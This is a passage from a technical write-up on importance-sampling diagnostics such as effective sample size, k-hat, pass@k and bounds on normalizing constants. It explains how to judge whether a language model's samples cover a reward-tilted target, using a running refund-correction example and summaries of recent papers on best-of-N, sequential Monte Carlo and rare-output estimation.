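where the perplexity of the weights is the entropy-based alternative to ESS. Perplexity is at least 1, so the estimate is at most log n. No choice of β can move the curve past that point.

Normally distributed rewards show how much of the true curve is missing. Gains in this table are in standard deviations of the base model's reward:

| n | Highest possible KL estimate | Average best reward in the sample | True limit at that KL |
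|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

With ten responses, the curve ends at a KL divergence of 2.3, where it is more than 25% too low. More responses extend the curve and reduce this error, but even with 10,000, the end of the curve is about 10% too low.

The BeaverTails curve ends at a KL divergence of 9.14, just below log 10,000 (9.21). This corresponds to a typical perplexity of 1.07 per prompt. ESS is never higher than perplexity, so the estimate for a typical prompt there depends on a single response out of 10,000. The TL;DR curve ends at 7.96, where the perplexity is about 3.5. The claim that 1,000 responses suffice cannot apply near the ends of these curves, because an estimate from 1,000 responses cannot exceed log 1,000, or about 6.9.

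This also affects the comparison with best-of-N. When the weights have collapsed onto the best of 10,000 responses, the estimated limit is practically the average reward of best-of-10,000. The close agreement between 2.76 and 2.72 therefore comes mostly from the method, and the true limit at that divergence may be higher. The comparison is more informative at smaller N, where the estimated limit draws on many more responses than best-of-N does. The result at smaller N is also plausible in theory. For normally distributed rewards, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 and gains 1.54 standard deviations, or 92% of the true limit.

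The curves look smooth even where the diagnostics for a single prompt would fail badly, because averaging over many prompts cancels much of the random error. But the shortfall from unsampled high-reward responses remains in the average, since it has the same sign on most prompts. A team that wants only a rough forecast of the average gain can accept a lower ESS per prompt than the 100 suggested above, as long as it treats the forecast as probably too low. It cannot rely on averaging for a conclusion about one particular prompt.

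### Rank weights for best-of-N

The weights so far describe the target π*. Best-of-N has its own importance weights, which depend on a response's rank instead of its reward. If no two responses tie, a response that scores higher than a share F of the base model's responses is N · F^(N−1) times as likely under best-of-N as under the base model. At N = 256, the weight is 20 for a response at the 99th percentile, 198 at the 99.9th, and nearly zero at the median.

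In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these weights to predict how accurate best-of-N would be on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They tested three language models of two to four billion parameters and two reward models that choose among the responses. For each of 3,973 problems, they stored 512 responses and assumed that a developer knows whether one of them, picked at random, is correct. They used the other 511 only to estimate that response's rank. This setup imitates a company that has user feedback on one answer per question.

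The ESS of the rank weights fell steeply:

| N | ESS |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,973 |
| 256 | about 25 |
| 512 | about 10 |

At N = 512, only 0.5% of the problems, or about 20, had a weight above zero. A response can have a positive weight at that N only if none of the other 511 responses to the same problem outscores it.

This ESS counts prompts, because each prompt contributes a single weighted response. An ESS of 25 means that about 25 problems determine the estimated accuracy over all 3,973. The ESS doesn't measure how many good responses the model has for any one problem.

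Rank weights carry almost no information about the base model. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any model and any scoring function without ties, so C is always N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. After adjusting for the fact that each rank is based on only 511 other responses, one can predict an ESS of 23 at N = 256 and 8 at N = 512 without looking at any data. The observed values are slightly higher, probably because some responses tie. A team can use the ESS of rank weights to decide whether it has enough feedback data to evaluate best-of-N, but should not treat it as a test of coverage.

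The effect on the estimates depended on the estimator. The simplest one multiplies each known result by its weight and averages over problems. At N = 256, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 92% to 95% of the time, but they were nearly useless because they were 0.63 to 0.74 wide and accuracy only ranges from 0 to 1. The typical error was 0.16 to 0.20, while a plain average of 25 pass/fail results would have a standard error of at most 0.1. The estimator did worse because it does not divide by the sum of the weights, which varied a lot.

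The second estimator predicts the accuracy with a model of the reward, then uses the weighted results only to correct that prediction. Its intervals were much narrower, 0.13 to 0.36 wide, but they contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, probably because the correction depends on a few heavily weighted problems. If the prediction happens to be right on all of those in a given sample, both the correction and its estimated variance are too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis warned about this behavior in variance estimates generally.

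Schweisthal and colleagues also used the estimates to choose N. Their cautious rule selects a larger N only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single sample is positive. With the second estimator and one of the reward models, the rule lowered accuracy in 12% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B and 14% for Qwen3.5-4B when N could go up to 256. Allowing N = 512 raised these rates to 24% and 33%. The simplest estimator almost never led to a harmful choice, because its intervals were so wide that the rule usually did not increase N.

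### Response length and weights on partial responses

Response length affects the ESS of reward-based weights, like their k-hat, only through the spread of the rewards. That spread tends to grow with length when the reward is summed over the response, as with a penalty for each unsupported sentence. The log-weight is then a sum over sentences, just as it is a sum over tokens when the target is another language model.

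In a simple model, ESS falls exponentially with response length. Suppose the log-weight of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means that the target typically changes a token's probability by about 10%. After T tokens, the log-weight is approximately normal with a variance of 0.01 · T, so ESS/n approaches exp(−0.01 · T) as n grows. That is 37% at 100 tokens, 0.7% at 500 and 0.005% at 1,000. A sample of 1,000 responses is therefore plenty for a short paragraph but far too small for a two-page answer, even though the target and the base model differ equally at every token.

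Sequential Monte Carlo avoids some of this loss by applying the weights while the text is still being written. It keeps a group of partial responses, extends each by a token, updates their weights, and periodically checks the ESS. If the ESS is too low, it resamples by copying partial responses with large weights, dropping those with small weights, and resetting all weights to be equal. The per-prompt procedure instead uses ESS to judge a finished sample.

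Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to reasoning problems in *Power-SMC*. Their target is the model's distribution raised to the power α = 4 and normalized, which makes already likely responses more likely. This target has the same form as π*, with log π_ref(y|x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1) = 1/3. The reward is a sum over tokens, so the length problem applies in full.

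They prove that one way of choosing the next token makes the weights as stable as possible at each step, which is to sample at a temperature of 1/α. Each step then multiplies the weight by

Σ_v p(v)^α

where p(v) is the model's probability for token v at that point. The factor does not depend on which token the method picks, but it does depend on the text so far. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 0.66 at α = 4. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the factor is 0.125, about five times smaller. Ten such differences between two partial responses make their weights differ by a factor of about 16 million. Even with the best possible sampling rule, weights therefore drift apart over a long response, and those that pass through many uncertain steps lose almost all their weight.

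Azizi and colleagues kept 64 partial responses, checked the ESS every 64 tokens, and resampled when it was below 32. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 76.2% accuracy on 500 competition math problems. Turning resampling off reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, because a few responses then held most of the weight. Resampling at nearly every opportunity reduced it by only 1 point. They also raised α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens to keep the weights from collapsing before the responses could diverge. Without this gradual increase, accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

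Resampling resets ESS to 64 even when many of the new partial responses are copies. On average, only about 14 of the previous ones survived. The number of distinct survivors is more informative than ESS right after resampling, so a team using sequential Monte Carlo should record it.

Weighting partial text can save many samples when errors show up early, because a method that weights only complete text will finish a program that already contains an error. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) generated Python code, database queries, robot goals and molecules under various constraints. Sequential Monte Carlo, which weights partial text, used five to ten times fewer samples than methods that weight only complete text and still outperformed them.

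To get this benefit, a team needs a useful score for unfinished text. The ideal score for a partial response is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might complete it, which Loula and colleagues describe as generally intractable to compute. The refund team's checker detects a correction only after the model has written it, so a response that opens with a polite summary of the customer's question would get no credit until the correction appears. A poor substitute score might cause the method to drop that response just before the correction.

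## Missed warnings and false alarms

A team wants to know about all the responses the base model could give, but it calculates ESS and k-hat only from the responses it has sampled. These diagnostics can miss a warning by showing no problem when the sample contains none of the desired responses. They can also raise a false alarm, indicating a problem when the planned method would have reached the desired behavior.

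### A perfect ESS without a single success

Suppose the refund team's base model corrects the customer's mistake only once in 100,000 responses. The team sets β to 0.062, so a success weighs ten million times as much as a failure. Corrections then have 99% of the target policy's probability. C is about 98,000, so 1,000 responses give n/C = 0.01 effective samples.

The team draws 1,000 responses. There is a 99% chance that none is a correction, in which case all the weights are equal and ESS is exactly 1,000, the best possible value. In the other 1% of cases, the sample nearly always contains one correction, and ESS drops to about 1. Over many repetitions, ESS would average about 990, nearly 100,000 times too high.

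Drawing more responses makes the result look better before it looks worse:

| Responses drawn | Chance of no success | n/C | Most likely ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 | 100,000 or 1 (equally likely) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 10 | about 10 |

ESS is a fair estimate of n/C only in the last row, where the team has drawn enough responses to count the successes directly.

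k-hat fails for the same reason. With a pass/fail checker it is undefined, since all the weights tie. A continuous score gives a definite answer, and it is the wrong one. Suppose a reward model scores failures around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and corrections at 1. At the same β, a sample of 1,000 failures has an ESS of about 790 and a k-hat near 0.1, so it passes both tests comfortably. k-hat extrapolates from the largest weights in the sample, and here these all belong to slightly better failures.

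In an example from Yao and colleagues, the target has two distant peaks, with 80% and 20% of the probability, and the approximation matches only one. The weights are constant and k is 0, even if that is the smaller peak. They suggest detecting the missed peak by using the weighted samples to estimate the KL divergence from the target to the approximation, but that estimate has the same weakness. From 1,000 equal weights, the refund team would estimate a KL divergence of 0, while the true value is 11.3.

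They also observe that in practice a missing peak usually disturbs the weights elsewhere, as it did for the cancer classifier with a k-hat of 9.8. Something similar may happen with language models. If a base model rarely corrects the mistake but sometimes comes close, and the reward gives partial credit, these near misses stretch the upper tail of the weights and raise k-hat. A pass/fail checker scores near misses the same as any other failure, so k-hat can't reflect them.

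Finding some successes in the sample doesn't guarantee coverage either. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes samplers that produce many instances of a rare event, all with moderate weights. Their sample variance is reassuringly low, but they badly underestimate the event's probability. Suppose the refund team gives a bare correction a reward of 1 and a correction with store-credit advice a reward of 2. The base model produces bare corrections 30% of the time and corrections with the advice once in 10,000 responses. At β = 0.1, corrections with the advice have 88% of the target's probability, but nine out of ten samples of 1,000 responses contain none. A sample without any has around 300 successes and an ESS of about 300, even though n/C is 0.13.

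These cases all support Chatterjee and Diaconis's objection to diagnostics that share the weaknesses of the estimates they check. Vehtari and Bockting (2026) guard against this problem in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* by adding separate reliability checks to their own error estimates. For the refund team, the simplest such check is to count the successes. If none of 1,000 responses succeeds, the team can rule out a success rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but any lower rate remains possible.

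### Experiments on neural samplers

The same failure occurs in neural samplers, networks that learn to draw from a distribution given only its formula. The sampler corresponds to the base model. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, first built a sampler designed to fail. The target had eight well-separated peaks in 16 dimensions, and the sampler reproduced only one, which held 12.9% of the probability. The effective sample size divided by the number of samples (ESS/n) was 0.979, 0.987 and 0.996 in different runs, even though 87% of the target was missing.

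Samplers that Xu trained with a standard method behaved the same way. They reached two of the eight peaks and missed 78% to 87% of the target, while ESS/n was 0.907, 0.927 and 0.965.

In the designed example, the sampler's probability for every output it can produce is the target's divided by 0.129. Every weight is therefore 0.129, which gives the maximum ESS because the weights are equal. ESS remains high even if the sampler matches the covered part of the target slightly imperfectly. Xu proves that if the sampler's log-probabilities are within δ of those of the covered part, renormalized, then ESS/n in a large sample is at least exp(−4δ), however much of the target is missing. For δ = 0.01, this minimum is 96%.

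Effective sample size (ESS) falls when a sampler reaches every peak but samples them in the wrong proportions. On a target with 32 peaks, a sampler that drew equally from all of them gave some peaks too little probability, with a total shortfall of 64%, and ESS/n was 0.14.

Xu's proposed check looks for the missing peaks directly:

1. Start an optimizer from many scattered points and let each run climb to a nearby peak of the target.
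2. Estimate each peak's share of the target, p_j, from its height and curvature.
3. Assign draws from the sampler to the nearest peak, which gives the sampler's shares q_j.
4. Add up the shortfalls, Σ_j max(p_j − q_j, 0).

On three targets with known answers, the estimate was within 0.02 of the true missing share on average and used 2.7% as much compute as training the sampler. A carefully tuned sequential Monte Carlo method used between 70% and 282% as much compute as training and was more accurate on only one of the three targets.

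The check can also miss peaks. With R starting points, it will often miss a peak that fewer than one in R starts would reach. In one run, the search found the same four of eight peaks with a quarter of its budget as with all of it, so it looked complete, but the estimate was off by 0.29. Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out unseen peaks.

The result about ESS also applies to text, except that a language model gives corrections some probability, whereas the designed sampler practically never reaches the missing peaks. A large enough sample of text would therefore contain a correction, but this difference hardly matters at ordinary sample sizes. Xu notes that with 40,000 draws, a peak that receives a hundred-thousandth of the sampler's draws is indistinguishable from one that receives none. The refund team's success rate is just as low, and its sample is smaller.

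The check does not carry over to language models because it needs the slope and curvature of the target, which do not exist for sequences of discrete tokens. Xu excludes discrete spaces for this reason. But the reasoning behind the check still applies. One example of what a sampler is missing may be enough to show the gap, and the example does not have to come from the sampler.

### Testing with responses from another source

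An employee can write a correction in a minute. The team can then run the base model over the text once and multiply the token probabilities to get the response's probability. Suppose the correction has ten tokens with a geometric average probability of 25%, and an unnormalized weight of ten million. The response's probability is then about one in a million, so it adds about 10 to Z(x). All failures together add at most 1. Corrections therefore have at least about 10/11, or 91%, of the target policy's probability, and a sample without any correction cannot represent the target, however high its ESS is.

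This argument can reveal a gap in coverage but cannot rule one out. A low probability for one long response is also no evidence of poor coverage. For example, a 100-token correction with an average probability of 50% per token has a probability of about 10^−30 and adds almost nothing to Z(x), but the base model might still produce corrections often, in any of a vast number of other wordings.

For long responses, the individual token probabilities are more useful than the probability of the whole response. If the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 50,000 to the opening "Actually" of a correction, but a reasonable probability to every later token, then it rarely starts a correction but can finish one. The team could confirm this by sampling continuations after "Actually".

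With samples drawn from the target policy itself, the team could estimate C. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022), a paper about neural samplers, points out that an estimate of ESS/n from the sampler's own draws is insensitive to peaks the sampler misses, while an estimate from target samples can reveal them. The second estimate is 1 divided by the average weight of the target samples. In the refund example, a single response from the target would be a correction 99% of the time, and its weight, about 99,000, would be close to the true C. A thousand responses from the base model would almost always give an estimate of 1 for C.

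Samples from the target policy are hard to get. Employees and stronger models write corrections in their own styles, which the target policy may rarely use. Unless the developer wants the model to imitate them, their responses test whether the base model covers those styles rather than the desired behavior.

### Two-sided bounds on the normalizing constant

A sample without successes also gives a wrong value for Z(x), the average unnormalized weight. In the refund example, the true value is 101, but the sampled weights average 1. Independent evidence about Z(x) would reveal the error. In 2024, researchers developed a way to get this evidence for language models by calculating upper and lower bounds on log Z(x).

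Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from K responses. In the simplest version of their method:

- For the lower bound, draw all K responses from the base model and take the logarithm of their average unnormalized weight. Its expected value is at most log Z(x), because the logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, too low.
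- For the upper bound, replace one of the K responses with an exact sample from the target policy and repeat the calculation. The expected value is now at least log Z(x), because a target sample tends to have a high weight.

In the refund example, log Z(x) is 4.62, and the bounds are:

| K | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 9.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.56 | 4.67 |

The gap of 9 in the first row is a clear warning where ESS gives none. If the team uses soft best-of-N, which picks one of the K responses with probability proportional to its weight, the gap also bounds the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the distribution of the chosen response and the target.

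The upper bound requires an exact target sample, and a correction written by an employee is not a valid substitute. If the base model produced corrections only once in a trillion responses, almost any exact sample from the target at this β would be a failure, yet the employee's correction would still push the upper value above 9. A large gap would then mean only that the result from that sample is inconclusive.

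Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories. The target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. They got exact samples by drawing stories from the base model until one qualified, which could take hundreds of thousands of draws. The base-model samples used for plain weighting generally included no qualifying story, so the resulting lower bound was uninformative.

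They therefore trained a "twist" function to predict from a partial story how likely the finished story was to qualify. When sequential Monte Carlo used these predictions to decide which partial stories to copy, the two bounds eventually met. When the predictions also changed the next-token probabilities, the bounds met with far fewer samples.

A team that finds its exact sample by drawing until one appears already has a rough estimate of the success rate, which is most of what it wanted to know. If the first correction arrives after roughly 100,000 draws, the rough estimate is 1 in 100,000. The bounds are more useful for graded rewards, or when one exact sample can be used to evaluate many methods.

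Exact samples take almost no compute when the task is to write text that leads to a required ending. Zhao and colleagues had the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last ten as the required ending, which made the first 15 an exact sample from the target for that ending. But this method cannot test endings that the base model practically never writes, because the model has to write each ending itself.

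They also used the bounds to measure how far trained models were from the target in both directions. The KL divergence averaged over a model's own responses can be low even if the model has dropped part of the target, but averaging over target samples penalizes this. For a related target of toxic stories, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO had the lowest divergence on its own responses, at 0.98. On target samples its divergence was 1.32, higher than the 1.07 and 1.12 of two methods that train toward target samples. In the task with required endings, PPO's divergence on target samples was 14.1, compared with 4.9 for the best method.

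### Estimation needs more than selection

A low ESS can also be a false alarm. The refund team's original sample had ten successes among 1,000 responses, and at β = 0.1 its ESS was 10, far below the suggested minimum of 100. Yet best-of-300 returns a correction about 95% of the time.

The diagnostics were designed for estimating averages, which takes many effective samples, while best-of-N needs only one good response. When β is small and the success rate is p, an effective sample size of 100 takes about 100/p draws, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p. For the refund team, whose success rate is 1%, that is 10,000 draws for the first and 300 for the second. Reinforcement learning falls between the two because it needs repeated successes during training.

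Continuous scores can produce the same false alarm. If rewards are normally distributed and s/β = 3, both diagnostics will probably give a warning. The target's mean reward is then three standard deviations above the base model's, but a developer who cares only about reward can match that mean by sampling about 500 responses per prompt from the base model and keeping the best.

Estimates can be more accurate than their variance suggests. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe how Donald Knuth used importance sampling to count the paths across a 10-by-10 grid that never visit a point twice, and estimated about 1.6 × 10^24. He doubted his estimates because they fluctuated hugely along the way, but an exact calculation later showed that they were surprisingly accurate.

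k-hat has false alarms of its own. Vehtari and Bockting cite work by Riha and colleagues in which k-hat exceeded 0.7 although the estimates stayed close to a reference value. Their explanation is that the sampled values can look like draws from a heavy-tailed distribution whose tail in fact ends at some unknown point. The error depends on where it ends.

In the earlier example of an exponential reward cut off at 1, k-hat was near 0.8, and about 24% of the target's responses scored higher than anything in the sample. With a cutoff at 0.4, that share would be only about 6%. The two samples would look almost identical, so k-hat would trigger the same warning for both.

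When the target is another language model, differences in wording alone can make ESS very low for long solutions. A developer who needs only correct answers can avoid this false alarm by comparing final answers, as in the answer-level coverage profile.

### Reaching a distant target in steps

A warning can be correct for a single reweighting but a false alarm for a method that moves gradually. A developer can choose a sequence of targets with decreasing β, train the model to match the first, and then use samples from the updated model to approach the next. If 1/β increases by h in one step, the weights for that step are only exp(h · r).

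Take the base model with a 1% success rate and a target with β = 0.1, so that 1/β must rise from 0 to 10. Four steps of h = 2.5 give the following values of n/C for 1,000 fresh responses per step, provided that training matches each intermediate target exactly:

| | Success rate before | Success rate after | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1% | 11% | 500 |
| Step 2 | 11% | 60% | 289 |
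| Step 3 | 60% | 95% | 664 |
| Step 4 | 95% | 99.6% | 956 |
| Single jump | 1% | 99.6% | 10 |

The improvement depends on sampling new responses at each step. If the team reweighted the same 1,000 responses four times, each response's four weights would multiply to its weight in the single jump, and the effective sample size (ESS) would again be 10.

Every step must also provide some signal. At a success rate of one in 100,000, the first 1,000 responses will probably all be failures. Their weights are then equal at every h, so the first step changes nothing and the second starts from the same point. Feng and colleagues describe the same limit for tempering, which approaches a difficult distribution through easier ones. If none of the chains has visited a region, the final sample cannot include it.

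Partial credit can provide a training signal when full successes are too rare. Suppose a correction requires three stages, and the base model completes each one 2% of the time after completing the one before. It completes all three in about one of 125,000 responses. But it completes the first stage in about 20 of 1,000, so rewarding that stage gives training something to reinforce from the start. Once most responses complete the first stage, about 20 in 1,000 will complete the second, which can then be rewarded too.

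In *Discrete Tilt Matching*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the stepwise approach to masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in flexible order instead of from left to right. They consider it usually unworkable to reweight the original model's samples all the way to the final target and train on them, because the weights vary so much that the model collapses onto a few responses. Their method trains on responses weighted by exp(h · r), then samples from the updated model and repeats.

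In a maze experiment that rewarded valid paths for staying away from the center, a step size of 2.5 preserved a variety of good paths, while a step size of 7.5 led to many near-identical ones with the same total compute. The smaller steps worked well only when combined with a technique that reduces noise in the training signal.

On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression with a given value, a step of 6 worked best, though steps of 1.5, 3 and 12 remained competitive. With very small steps, errors accumulate because training never matches an intermediate target exactly.

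In the Countdown experiment, the original model solved 16.8% of the puzzles overall, but only 1.95% of those that need multiplication or division. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that after training with the stepwise method, it solved 81.3% overall and 2.78% of the harder type. Training with a competing reinforcement learning method reduced the score on the harder type to 0%. The stepwise method therefore preserved the rare ability but barely strengthened it, and nearly all of the gain came from puzzles that the model already solved more often.

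In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) tried a related approach on an ordinary left-to-right model, the same small story-writing model that Zhao and colleagues used. The reward was the logarithm of a story's toxicity probability. Rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of the base model's stories at β = 1 and 0.06% at β = 0.1. To reach the β = 0.1 target, they worked in rounds. In each round they generated stories with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, trained the model on them, and then trained a new twist function.

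Kim and colleagues always defined the target using the original base model. After the first round, the weight of a story includes the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the updated one, which keeps the target from drifting as the model changes. The KL divergence from the target to the twisted model's distribution fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and to 7.02 after two. The second round barely reduced the divergence, but the generated stories kept moving toward the target in toxicity and variety.

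### Telling the four outcomes apart

The examples below assume the refund team plans to use best-of-1,000 with its pass/fail checker at β = 0.1. A gap means this method would usually fail to return a correction.

| Diagnostics | Gap? | Example with 1,000 responses | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | No | 300 corrections, ESS about 300 | Count the successes, and confirm that the checker rewards everything the team wants |
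| No warning | Yes (missed warning) | No corrections, ESS 1,000, true rate one in 100,000 | Count the successes, then compute the base model's probability for a short written correction |
| Warning | No (false alarm) | Ten corrections, ESS about 10 | Draw 1,000 more responses, which should contain about ten more corrections |
| Warning | Yes | One lucky correction, ESS about 1, true rate one in 100,000 | Draw 5,000 more responses, which will probably contain no further corrections |

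## Estimating rare success directly

When a behavior either occurs in a response or does not, the team can ignore the importance weights and estimate the base model's success probability, p. The confidence interval for p remains valid even when the sample contains no successes.

### pass@k and its estimator

Researchers usually convert p into pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses succeeds. If c of n responses succeed, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends the estimate

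pass@k ≈ 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all subsets of k responses that contain no success. Each subset is a set of k independent draws from the base model, so it contains no success with probability (1 − p)^k. The average over all subsets has the same expected value, which makes the estimate unbiased for any n of at least k. The binomial coefficients are huge, but the fraction equals the product of 1 − k/(n − i) for i from 0 to c − 1, which is easy to compute.

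For the refund team's ten successes in 1,000 responses, the unbiased estimate of pass@100 is 65.3%. Putting p = 0.01 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 63.4%. This simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average, because (1 − p)^k rises more when the team underestimates p than it falls when the team overestimates p by the same amount. The difference is larger in small samples. With one success among 100 responses, half of all subsets of 50 contain it, so the unbiased estimate of pass@50 is 50%, while the simpler method gives 39.5%. According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), the unbiased estimator is still standard for code generation.

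The team could also draw exactly k responses and check whether any of them succeeds. This estimate is unbiased too, but it is always 0 or 1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance of this estimate is (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k). For p = 1% and k = 100, the standard deviation is 48 percentage points. With 1,000 responses, averaging the results from ten separate batches of 100 reduces it to 15 points, and averaging over all subsets of 100 reduces it to about 12.

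Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of p. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for ten successes in 1,000 responses runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, so pass@100 could be between 38% and 84%.

### What a sample without successes rules out

If the success rate is p, all n responses fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after zero successes:

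p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Responses, all failures | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or one in 334 |
| 100,000 | 0.003%, or about one in 33,000 |
| 3 million | about one in a million |

Even the 100,000 failures in the second row leave open the rate of one in 100,000 from the earlier example.

The bound for a single prompt can mislead when a team tests many prompts. Suppose the team draws 1,000 responses to each of 200 prompts. If the true rate were 0.3% on every prompt, about ten prompts would still show no success. For bounds that hold on all 200 prompts at once with 95% confidence, the team has to replace 3/n with about 8.3/n, which is 0.83% here. Pooling the responses bounds only the average rate over the prompts. If all 200,000 responses fail, that average is below about 0.0015%, but one prompt could still have a rate of 0.3% if the others are at zero.

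### Errors by the checker

All of these calculations assume that the checker is always right. Suppose it recognizes 90% of real corrections but also passes 1% of failures:

| True success rate | Share of responses that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |

The refund team's ten passes in 1,000 responses are what this checker would report, on average, for a base model that never succeeds. Below a true rate of 1%, most passes are false positives, and the pass rate barely changes as the true rate falls. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.1% from zero would take about 50,000 responses, even if the team knew the checker's false-positive rate exactly.

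Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this problem, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to language models that grade other models' responses. If s is the share of real successes that pass and f is the share of failures that pass, then

true rate = (pass rate − f) / (s − f)

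The team has to estimate s and f from responses that people have labeled. If the checker passes three of 300 labeled failures, the 95% interval for f runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. With a pass rate of 1%, the corrected success rate could be anything from 0.9% down to an impossible negative number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the variance of the corrected rate grows like 1/(s − f)², so a weak checker makes the estimate very imprecise. The paper also warns against using one set of labels to compare different models. If the checker's error rates differ between two base models, the corrected rates can put them in the wrong order.

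If the checker misses successes, the estimated rate will be too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of customer transactions that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction cannot help here because it returns zero or less whenever the judge reports no defects. If a checker recognizes only 20% of successes, the upper bound after 1,000 reported failures rises from 0.3% to 3/(0.2 · 1,000), or 1.5%.

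When a behavior is rare, the simplest way to catch false positives is to read every response that passes the checker. The refund team has only ten, so this takes a few minutes. Finding the successes the checker missed takes much longer, since they could be anywhere among the other 990 responses.

### The probability of a known good response

The probability the base model assigns to an employee's correction can reveal a gap in coverage. It is also a lower bound on p, because p is the sum of the probabilities of all successful responses. Adding the probabilities of several different corrections gives a tighter lower bound.

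Even the better bound can be far too low. Suppose a correction has ten places where the base model chooses among three equally likely phrasings, which gives 3^10, or 59,049, wordings. If the base model produces a correction 1% of the time, each wording has a probability of about one in 5.9 million. A team that scored 100 of these wordings would find only 0.17% of the total probability of a correction.

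Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, faced this choice when they measured how likely models were to reveal dangerous chemical and biological information. They used three measures:

- **The probability of one fixed sentence that gives the information.** This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses equally informative sentences, such as one that names the same ingredients in a different order.
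- **The probability of the key word, given the part of the sentence before it.** This is just as cheap and usually much higher, but it assumes that someone has already written the start of the sentence for the model.
- **The share of sampled responses that contain the key word anywhere.** This is closest to what they wanted to know, but the sampling is expensive.

Only the fixed sentence gives a lower bound on the probability of the behavior. The key word can be very likely after an opening the model almost never writes, and a sampled response can mention the key word without giving useful instructions.

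### Events too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities too small to measure by plain sampling within their budget. They fed random token sequences to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next token. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model calls. A plain sample of that size would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of containing a one-in-a-billion event.

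Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects for how much more often the search produces them than ordinary sampling would. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimates the probability from its tail, without needing an input that triggers the token. On the four-layer model, the typical error (calculated from their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale) was a factor of about 5 for the best importance sampling method and 9 for the best extrapolation method, compared with 14 for guessing the same constant for every token.

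These errors would be larger in real use. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve they fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It raises a threshold step by step and estimates how often activations that passed one threshold also pass the next. Five steps with a 10% chance each, for example, give a total probability of one in 100,000. In their experiments with the same kind of small models, this method had less bias than activation extrapolation, which tended to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu note that overestimates can be the safer error in an audit for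 catastrophic failures. In a coverage test, overestimates are the worse error because they can lead a team to start training that has no chance of working.

Wu and Hilton studied random inputs and a deterministic output, while the refund team has a fixed prompt and random responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated that second kind of probability for harmful responses. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and averaged

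(1 if the response is harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

The average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate. To keep the ratio from varying too much over a long response, they could switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so only those tokens affect the ratio. The refund team could similarly add an instruction to look for mistakes, sample corrections from the instructed model, and weight each one by how likely it is without the instruction.

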